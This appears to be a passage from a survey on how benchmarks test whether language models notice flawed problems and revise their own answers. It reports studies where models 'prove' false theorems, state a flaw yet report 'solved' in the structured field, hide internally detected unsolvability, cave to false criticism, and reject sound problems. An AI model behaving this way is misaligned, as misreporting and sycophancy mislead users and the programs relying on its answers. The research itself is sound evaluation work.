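*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the first kind of damage. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. A premise is missing if F(P, Q) contained exactly one answer before the evaluator removed that premise from P, but no longer does. Deleting the pump's rate meets this definition, but deleting the tank's colour would not.

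A model can make two kinds of error on such a test:

- The missed-flaw rate is the share of damaged problems that the model answers as if they were sound.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound problems that it rejects.

A model that objected to every problem would miss no flaws, so a test with only damaged problems would give it a perfect score. The evaluator would discover its 100% false-alarm rate only by including the sound versions too. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound and an impossible version. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 10 of the impossible problems, which would look like partial success if it had not also rejected 14 of the sound ones. Each time, it said the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

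### Why answer keys and step checkers miss the failure

People who write answer keys assume that each question has an answer. When developers find a faulty problem in an ordinary test, they repair or remove it, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, and a model that objected to the problem gets no credit for doing so. An evaluator could add "no valid answer" to the key, but only after working out which problems are faulty.

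Step checkers usually take the problem statement as given. Lee and Hockenmaier's factuality criterion, for example, accepts a fact that agrees with the problem statement. In the contradictory version of the pump problem, one solver might use the rate of 8 litres a minute and get 15 minutes. Another might use the 100 litres that remain, calculate a rate of 4 litres a minute and get 30 minutes. Every step in both solutions follows from something in the problem. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so checking only for validity cannot rule out any answer.

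A step checker has a better chance of catching the errors that result from the other two kinds of damage. An invented rate of 10 litres a minute does not follow from anything in the problem, and a proof of a false claim must contain an error if the premises are consistent. But the checker would report only a faulty step, not the model's real mistake, which was to accept the task.

Models can also supply the false premise themselves. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a model's proof that begins by asserting, without a citation, that two measures from quantum field theory are equivalent. This claim is false, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it. A step checker with enough knowledge could mark the claim as an error because it is part of the proof. If the claim had been in the question instead, the proof might have contained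 no faulty step.

### Missing facts and unanswerable questions

Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 grade-school problems in GSM8K, and people then discarded any still solvable. GPT-4o judged whether each reply identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for more information. The table gives the results and average reply length in tokens for five models.

| Model | Objected, damaged | Objected, sound | Length, damaged | Length, sound |
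|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek R1's output | 24.6% | 0.2% | 2,302 | 519 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |

False alarms were very rare on these easy problems, but even o1 missed 44% of the flaws. The reasoning models wrote more than twice as much when a fact was missing, and most of them pointed out the problem less often than the non-reasoning models did. Their reasoning often identified the gap early, then kept returning to the question and suggesting what the user might have meant. Given only the question "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

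*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of problems, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary context or don't make clear what the user wants. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. For maths and science, the researchers took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question.

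The main score, recall, is how often the model abstained when it should have. It equals 1 minus the missed-flaw rate. The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable facts to nearly zero on a medical one. Llama's average recall barely changed between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science.

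The grader was a small Llama model whose labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Its mistakes could hide small differences between models, though they are less likely to explain a drop that appears on every dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues also forced the reasoning models to start their final answer after 4,000 tokens. One of the two, s1.1, averaged 5,024 tokens on Fan and colleagues' damaged problems, so the limit may have cut off its reasoning on some problems before it reached a conclusion. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to that limit, raised its accuracy but left its abstention on maths problems unchanged or worse.

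The reasoning traces in AbstentionBench expressed more uncertainty than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but don't indicate this in their responses. An evaluator who reads only the answer therefore can't tell whether a model missed a flaw in the problem or detected it and answered anyway.

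Results also depend on how noticeable the damage is. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a test of 274 damaged problems in six categories. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a qualifier or condition had changed, and none did well in all six categories.

### Choosing the right question

Asking for the pump's rate is more useful than objecting to the pump problem. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether a model can find the one question whose answer makes a problem solvable. It represents each problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and constraints that link them. A variable is sufficient if learning its value would determine the answer.

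In one of their examples, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

Asking for x₀ is sufficient, but asking for x₁ is useless because the problem already gives it. Answering that no question is needed is wrong because y could be anything. A solver can identify x₀ as the value to ask for by working backwards from y and checking which of the values y depends on are unknown.

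The benchmark has problems of this kind in grade-school maths, logic and planning. The planning task is to rearrange stacks of blocks without knowing the full starting position. Li and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best models chose a right question more than 80% of the time in maths but only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. These lower scores are still far better than chance, since random guessing would take about 6 tries on average to find a right question in the logic problems and more than 18 in the planning problems.

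Some models chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts, so *QuestBench* measures something that ordinary tests miss. Its task is easier than a real conversation because the list of possible questions is a hint that something may be missing, and a model could do well with the list but never ask a question on its own. Real requests may also lack several facts. A model that asks the right questions about all but one of them still faces a QuestBench-type problem, so Li and colleagues treat accuracy with one missing fact as an upper limit on accuracy with more.

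AbstentionBench, QuestBench and the study by Fan and colleagues all tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Evidence on models from 2026 comes mainly from tests that use false theorems and impossible engineering problems.

### False theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 false statements made from 2025 competition problems. A language model altered each problem, using the official solution to make the false statement plausible, and an IMO medallist revised or discarded the results. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version wrongly states that the difference is 40 and asks for a proof.

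A model judge then sorted the replies into four classes:

- Ideal: the model disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem.
- Corrected: it recovers the original theorem without disproving the false one.
- Detected: it identifies the statement as false but doesn't recover the original.
- Sycophantic: it offers a proof of the false statement.

The judge agreed with human labels 95% of the time. The researchers also gave the models the original problems. The table shows four of the ten models.

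| Model | "Proved" the false statement | Solved the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost the same share of the original problems, but DeepSeek "proved" nearly twice as many false statements. Mathematical ability explains only part of the failure. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 21.5% of those it could solve and 47.7% of those it couldn't.

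The label "sycophantic" implies that the model goes along with the user, but a model that can't solve the original problem may be unable to see that the altered statement is false. The 21.5% figure is better evidence of misplaced agreement, because GPT-5 had shown it could prove the true version. Even so, the false version might be harder to refute than the true one is to prove.

BrokenArXiv, part of the MathArena platform, uses 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it can't prove it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these pass rates:

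| Model | Passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so a model can be excellent at proving true statements and still claim to prove most false ones. Grading this test is probably more reliable than grading proofs, because the judge only has to decide whether the model claims to have a proof. But all 87 statements are false, so a model that always declined would score 100%. MathArena's other tests would expose such a model, though they don't measure how often a model rejects a true research statement.

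### Noticing a flaw and still reporting success

Yang and Wang's study, which includes models from September 2026, pairs each sound problem with an impossible version that differs in one value or assumption. Two independent calculation methods confirmed every answer and every impossibility. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed. The researchers counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or the model withheld an answer. They also gave the models 25 separate sound problems.

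| Model | Sound problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected all 30. Opus 4.8 solved more of the sound problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only a quarter as many impossible ones. Apart from GPT-OSS-120B, the models rarely rejected a sound problem, and they identified the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections of impossible problems.

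In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads would lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the rest and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact with the bed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 built its calculation on the reading.

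Fable 5.1's reply was typical of how the newer models failed. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. According to AI raters and numerical checks, in 11 of those replies the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". Eight of the 12 were beam problems, which have an obvious fix (ignoring one gauge), so the pattern may be less common with other kinds of flaw.

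The scores can also be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a new run that began about a day later. In that run it still solved 28 of the 30 sound problems paired with the impossible ones. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or whether its behaviour varies more than the first three runs showed.

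The wording of the status field made an even larger difference. In the later runs, the researchers also tried replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws.

| Model | Rejected: "cannot solve" | Rejected: "flawed" | Sound solved: "cannot solve" | Sound solved: "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
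| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Models may have avoided the label "cannot solve" when they could solve a corrected version of the problem. Asking for a defect type may also have prompted them to look for a defect. However, three of the four models solved fewer sound problems with the new field. Sonnet 5.5 made three more rejections with it but did not improve overall, handling both versions correctly in 25 pairs, compared with 26 with the old field.

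### When a repair is the better reply

If the pump problem says "8 litres a minuet", a model should read "minuet" as "minute" and solve the problem. Only one reading makes sense, and correcting the spelling without comment saves the user time. A test that counted this as a missed flaw would penalize the model for being helpful.

The contradictory pump problem is different because it has two plausible repairs. The answer is 15 minutes if the 100 litres is wrong and 30 minutes if the pump's rate is wrong. If a model picks one without saying so, the user doesn't know that a choice was made. The beam problem is similar, since the gauge may be faulty or the bed may not behave as described. In such cases the most helpful reply is often to state the conflict and give an answer for each repair. Petrov and colleagues also consider it better to correct the user openly than to fix the problem silently.

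Benchmarks differ in how they score a model that names the flaw in a problem, answers a corrected version and reports "solved". Yang and Wang count this as a miss. BrokenMath would count an equivalent reply to a false theorem as a success, and AbstentionBench defines abstaining broadly enough to include answers with caveats. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on flawed requests for recommendations, scores detection, diagnosis and response quality separately, and treats repair, clarification and refusal as different strategies. This seems the fairest approach, since a single pass mark has to favour one strategy.

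The right score also depends on who receives the reply. An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's explanation learns that the gauge reading is inconsistent, but a program that reads only the status field receives "solved" and a set of numbers. In five of the 11 repaired replies, the model mentioned the repair in its prose but not in the structured answer such a program would use.

### Instructions that imply an answer exists

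A student who reads "prove that" in an exam assumes that the statement is true, and a model may reasonably do the same. Some missed flaws could therefore reflect obedience to the test's instructions more than an inability to question them. Results from tests with changed instructions support this. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without many more false alarms. In BrokenMath, telling models to check the statement first reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1%. Most of the improvement across models came from replies that corrected the problem without flagging the mistake, so users would still not learn that their theorem was false.

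Warning a model that a problem may be flawed tests whether it can find a flaw when it knows to look for one, while leaving out the warning tests whether it looks unprompted. The test without a warning is closer to ordinary use, because people who ask flawed questions usually don't notice the flaw. If a model finds the flaw only with the warning, better instructions may be enough to correct this. If it fails both times, it probably lacks the knowledge or skill.

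Permanent warnings would also cause false alarms. In an earlier trial by Yang and Wang on nine pairs, a prompt told models to check for flaws. Every model that had missed flawed problems then rejected more of them, but five models also rejected more sound problems. Half the problems in a paired test are flawed, but the share is probably much smaller in ordinary use. With the "flawed" field, Opus 4.8 rejected 2 of 30 sound problems. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 questions were flawed, it would reject about 66 sound questions and catch at most 10 flawed ones.

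## Testing whether a model challenges and revises its own answer

A model may need to question its own answer even when the problem is sound. Revision can keep a right answer right, make a right answer wrong, correct a wrong answer, or leave a wrong answer wrong. Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows only the net effect. In the table, three imaginary models each start with 80 right answers out of 100.

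| Model | Right stays right | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Wrong stays wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Model A changed none of its answers. Model C corrected all its mistakes but also changed a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. If the user can test answers reliably, for example by running code, C's revisions are valuable, because at least one of its two answers to every problem is right. Otherwise the user can't tell which of the two to trust.

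The net change also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Let a be its first accuracy, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and d the share of right answers it spoils:

change = (1 − a)r − ad

Suppose revision corrects 50% of a model's wrong answers (r) and makes 5% of its right answers wrong (d). At these rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 17 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses about 2. Revision can therefore look harmful on an easy test just because the model has few wrong answers to correct.

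### What prompts the revision

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25% and then raises the new price by 10%. The coat now costs £80 × 0.75 × 1.10 = £66. A careless solver might combine the two changes into a 15% cut and answer £68.

| Situation | First answer | What the model reads next | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | £66 or £68 | "Review your answer" | Keeps £66 or corrects £68 |
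| True criticism | £68 | "The 10% applies to the reduced price" | Changes to £66 |
| False criticism | £66 | "The two changes add up to a 15% cut" | Keeps £66 and explains why |

A model that always gave in would do perfectly on true criticism and fail every time on false criticism. A model that never changed its mind would do the reverse. To tell either of them from a model that judges the criticism, an evaluator has to use both kinds, with nothing in the wording to indicate which is which. (The criticism here is only an argument. Revision after new experimental results is a separate skill.)

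### Revision without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the model kept or changed its answer based only on its own review. In the other, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process once the answer was right.

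| Model and test | First answer | Revised without the key | Revised with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When a model revises only the answers that the key marks wrong, its accuracy can't fall. Some of the gain may not involve any reasoning. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a solver that knew an answer was wrong and guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would correct half its mistakes in two rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its mistakes.

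Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 1.2 points, but the model kept its first answer only 74.7% of the time. When it revised, it more often changed a correct answer to an incorrect one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2, an older Meta model, scored 62.0% on GSM8K before reviewing its answers. After one round of review, with no outside criticism of those answers, it scored 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems and 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

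The study found two other ways in which revision can look better than it is. A revising model gets several attempts, so it should be compared with a method that gets the same number. Debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, but a majority vote of nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The request to revise can also contain instructions that the original prompt left out. On a constrained writing task, earlier researchers had reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after revising.

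These models are now three years old, and developers have since trained newer models to write long reasoning traces that include corrections. The results are a poor guide to current ability, but the measurement problems still apply.

### When the model learns that it was wrong

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test in which each item has a tempting wrong answer. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. The writing task had no single right answer, but each new item had to be clear and fairly simple, have one correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and not copy an existing item.

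Of the first 256 items, 59 were valid (23%). The researchers then had the models explain why the rejected items had failed, write themselves advice and try again. This raised the share of valid items to 44%. Valid items carried over, so once again no right answer could become wrong.

Without any learning, a second try with a 23% chance of success on each failed item would have raised the overall pass rate to 41% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). When the models had to invent items, the pass rate rose from 17% to 28%, slightly less than the 31% expected without learning. When they could adapt existing trick questions, it rose from 29% to about 60%, well above the expected 49%. The calculation overstates the gain from chance, because the models that failed most at first were probably also less likely to succeed on a second try.

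In 97 of the 120 initial failures the researchers categorized, the models broke the same kind of rule again. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from lucky new attempts rather than from finding and fixing the error. This explanation fits the invented items better than the adapted ones. Three model judges decided which items were valid, and they agreed only moderately with human graders (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

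### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to apply that knowledge. To distinguish these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserts the same error into either the model's own unfinished reply or the user's message. In one example, the model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 = 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but not when it appeared in the model's own reply.

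Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output corrected 46.2% of very simple errors in its own reply and 90.6% of those in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 0.49. On harder errors the figures were 48.9% and 49.1%, and the blind spot was near zero. A low blind spot therefore means that a model corrects a similar share of errors in its own reply and in the user's message, though it may still miss most of them.

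Across 14 open models not specifically trained to reason, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Models trained to reason generally had a small or negative blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to ordinary training data, which rarely contains corrections. Training one small Llama model on 5,306 traces with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Besides authorship, the two placements differ in what the model has to do next. It must start a new reply when the error is in the user's message, while an error at the end of its own reply comes at a natural place to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from that of authorship. He also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how often they had the knowledge to catch their mistakes, but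 it also means that the 64.5% figure should not be read as a rate for everyday errors.

### SIEV: arguing against the model's own answer

SIEV is a procedure that tests how a model responds to a counterargument. Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, bases it on dialectics, the philosophical tradition associated with Hegel in which opposing views lead to a more complete one. It has three stages:

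1. **Thesis.** The model answers a question and gives its reasons.
2. **Antithesis.** A second copy of the same model criticizes the thesis and proposes a different answer. The prompt says to challenge the thesis "no matter what", even if it seems correct.
3. **Synthesis.** The first copy receives the criticism as comments from another agent, with an instruction to "update your answer".

Abbasloo, a researcher at Microsoft Research, applied this to 21 models on GSM8K and the MMLU exam questions. The thesis score pT is ordinary accuracy on the first answer, and the synthesis score pS is accuracy on the last. Opposition compliance, OC, is the share of questions on which the antithesis gives a different answer from the thesis. The dialectic score combines the last two:

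DS = pS × (0.7 + 0.3 × OC)

(The general formula allows other weights and can raise OC to a power. These are the values that Abbasloo used.)

For GPT-5-chat, a conversational version of GPT-5, DS = 0.562 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.852) = 0.537. For o3, DS = 0.936 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.955) = 0.923. The table gives these and four other results on GSM8K.

| Model | Thesis pT | Synthesis pS | OC | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
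| o3 | 97.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% | 92.3 |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 88.3% | 83.1% | 84.3 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 77.5 |
| o3-mini | 96.1% | 91.6% | 29.4% | 72.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8% | 84.4% | 15.5% | 63.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% | 85.2% | 53.7 |

On first answers, o3 and GPT-5-chat differ in accuracy by less than a point. After the criticism they differ by 37 points, far more than the variation between repeated runs.

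### What the fall in score measures

Abbasloo interprets a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the model's reasoning is fragile or that the model is replaying a familiar pattern. The four outcomes suggest a narrower reading, that the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. Only 3.6% of GPT-5-chat's answers were wrong at first, so it had few to correct. To fall by 40.2 points, it must have changed between 40.2% and 43.8% of all its answers from right to wrong. For o3, the range is 3.5% to 6.4%.

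Nearly all the criticism was also false. The antithesis contradicted GPT-5-chat's first answer on 85.2% of the problems, but that answer was wrong on at most 3.6%. So on at least 81.6% of the problems, the model had the right answer and was then given an argument for a wrong one. If it changed right answers only when the antithesis contradicted them, it changed them in about half of those cases.

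On GSM8K, SIEV is therefore mainly a test of resistance to false criticism. GPT-5-chat did badly, and it might well also give in when a user pushes back on a correct answer. But a model can solve a problem properly and still defer to a confident objection, so giving in doesn't show that the original reasoning was pattern replay. Holding firm doesn't prove the reasoning was sound either, since a model that had memorized the answer could just repeat it.

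Some of the fall may come from the prompt. "Update your answer" suggests that the answer should change, and the prompt describes the comments as help with the task. In the 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues, changing only the prompt's wording moved Llama-2's score by 14.5 points, even though the model received no criticism. An evaluator could measure this effect by using the same final prompt with a comment that agrees with the thesis, or by telling the model to change its answer only if the criticism is correct.

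The synthesis score is also a weak measure of synthesis. It grades the final answer a second time, so a model that repeats its right answer and ignores the objection gets full credit. For most arithmetic problems this is close to the best response, because there is nothing to gain from combining a right answer with a wrong one. Abbasloo acknowledges that SIEV doesn't assess the quality of the opposition or the synthesis, and that doing so may partly require human judges.

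Another difficulty is that DS rewards a model for disagreeing with itself. o3-mini ended with more correct answers than GPT-4 but has a much lower DS because its second copy usually kept the original answer. Abbasloo includes OC because a model can get a good synthesis score just by never facing opposition. But a critic that examines a correct answer and agrees with it has responded well, even though it hasn't followed the prompt. A model with perfect answers and no disagreement would score 70, the same as one with 70% correct answers and constant disagreement.

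A model's score also depends on how well its second copy criticizes, because a model that writes persuasive false arguments faces a harder test than one that writes weak ones. When Abbasloo had other models write the antithesis, GPT-5's synthesis score rose by 5.4 to 14 points, which would bring it as high as 96%, almost its original accuracy. Some of these models may have helped by offering better arguments, and others by rarely disagreeing. Testing every model against the same criticisms would make the scores easier to compare.

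Models can also keep a wrong answer even after generating the right one. On one MMLU physics question, GPT-5's first answer was wrong and its antithesis was right, but its synthesis kept the wrong answer for much the same faulty reasons. The models' first answers left more errors to correct on MMLU than on GSM8K, but none of the 21 models improved on average. o1 lost the least, at 0.7 points, although its antithesis disagreed with its first answer on 96% of the questions.

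### Checking without changing the answer

The four outcomes describe only the answer. A solution that reaches £66 by faulty reasoning counts as "right stays right" even if the model reviews it and misses the flaw. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such flaws. They damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to maths problems but kept the answers. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, substituted a circular argument or deleted a fact from the question so that the solution relied on an invented one. A model then graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws.

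All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also did well at grading solutions whose reasoning and answer were both right or both wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, their grading accuracy fell to 25.2% for o1, 51.6% for GPT-5 and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine. The researchers call the difference between solving and grading a production-evaluation gap.

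The gap was much smaller among 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly. However, the people saw only problems based on GSM8K, while the models also graded solutions to harder problems and did worse on those. People also did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step, so whether a missing step counts as a flaw may depend partly on how much a reader is willing to fill in.

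A similar doubt applies to an example in which GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular argument. The problem asks how many of 60 vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites made-up principles but also includes the statement that 20 and its double add up to 60. Sun and colleagues object that Astra credited the solution with an equation that wasn't in it, but a lenient teacher might do the same.

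Their explanation is that the models work out the answer, see that it matches the solution's answer and then approve the reasoning. To test this on four open models, they took flawed solutions that the models had accepted and replaced the models' internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one. The text of the reasoning stayed the same, but 52% to 86% of the verdicts changed. A model that reviews its own work this way can, like a final-answer grader, miss flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

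A model can also keep its answer and revise its confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models state their confidence, then read their own traces and state it again. One model had wrongly dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence. When asked to find flaws, it pointed out that it had relied on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered its confidence to 20%.

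This kind of review improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model can become better calibrated without finding its mistakes. If a model is right 60% of the time but always states 90% confidence, lowering that figure to 60% for every answer would make it perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Asking a model to look for flaws could have much the same effect.

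### Training a model to check itself

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to check their work as a side effect of learning to solve problems. They used three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, training one copy of each to solve maths problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right. Both copies were rewarded based on an automatic comparison with the answer key. The table shows accuracy at judging another model's solutions and average accuracy at solving six sets of problems.

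| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to check produced about the same solving ability as training to solve, with shorter traces. For the largest model, the average length fell from 4,458 tokens to 1,152. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving does not bring better checking. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the largest model checked answers almost as well after training to solve as after training to check, so the pattern may not hold for models of the size people normally use. In all three cases, "checking" meant predicting whether an answer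 matched the key, so the training would reward approving a correct answer reached by a bad argument.

Self-Step Rejection is meant to stop errors before the rest of the solution builds on them. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a small trainable component to a model without changing the model itself. The model proposes a step, and the component either accepts it or makes the model try again from the same point, up to a fixed limit.

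The training labels come from rollouts, as in Math-Shepherd. Suppose the model initially has an 89% chance of solving a problem, and the method allows a relative fall of 30%. The first step that clearly takes the chance below 62% is labeled "reject", and earlier steps that clearly leave it above 62% are labeled "accept". Later steps get no label, because their chances may be low only because of the rejected step. Xiong and colleagues measure the fall from the initial chance because single steps usually change the chance too little to detect. In one example, detecting a typical change would have required about 1,600 rollouts before and after the step.

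They tested the method on five sets of competition problems.

| Model | Single attempt | Random rejection | Self-Step Rejection | Majority vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

Self-Step Rejection used 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens as a single attempt, while the vote used seven to eight times as many. Random rejection, a control that gives the model new attempts without any judgement about which steps are bad, accounts for up to a third of the gain on GPT-OSS-20B and none of the gain on the other two models.

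Like a PRM trained on rollouts, the component predicts whether a step will lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is valid. It also acts before a step becomes part of the solution, so its results don't show whether a model can find an error in an answer it has already given.

### Whether "wait" marks a real check

Reasoning models often produce words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" partway through their reasoning. Tsui examined two collections of their traces and found that the median trace contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. These words aren't necessarily evidence that a model is checking its work.

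When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted errors, the average blind spot fell by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching DeepSeek R1's. But every item in his test contained an error, so the test doesn't show how often adding "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

When models write "wait" unprompted, it often seems to help less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) cites findings that "wait" tends to appear when a model is uncertain what to write next and is only weakly related to better performance, and that apparent reflection often turns into repetition. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark based on rebus puzzles, cites evidence that some self-checking steps are decorative. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) reports that removing "wait" and similar words makes reasoning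 more efficient, because they can lead to repeated, needless checks.

Models use the word "wait" in several ways. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability a model assigns to its answer and finds the point where that probability jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually introduces another idea or extends the current one, while a "wait" after it usually introduces a double-check or a summary. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change as a moment of insight only if the model abandons its first strategy for one of a different kind and its performance improves. A model that writes "wait" and repeats the same multiplication would not qualify.

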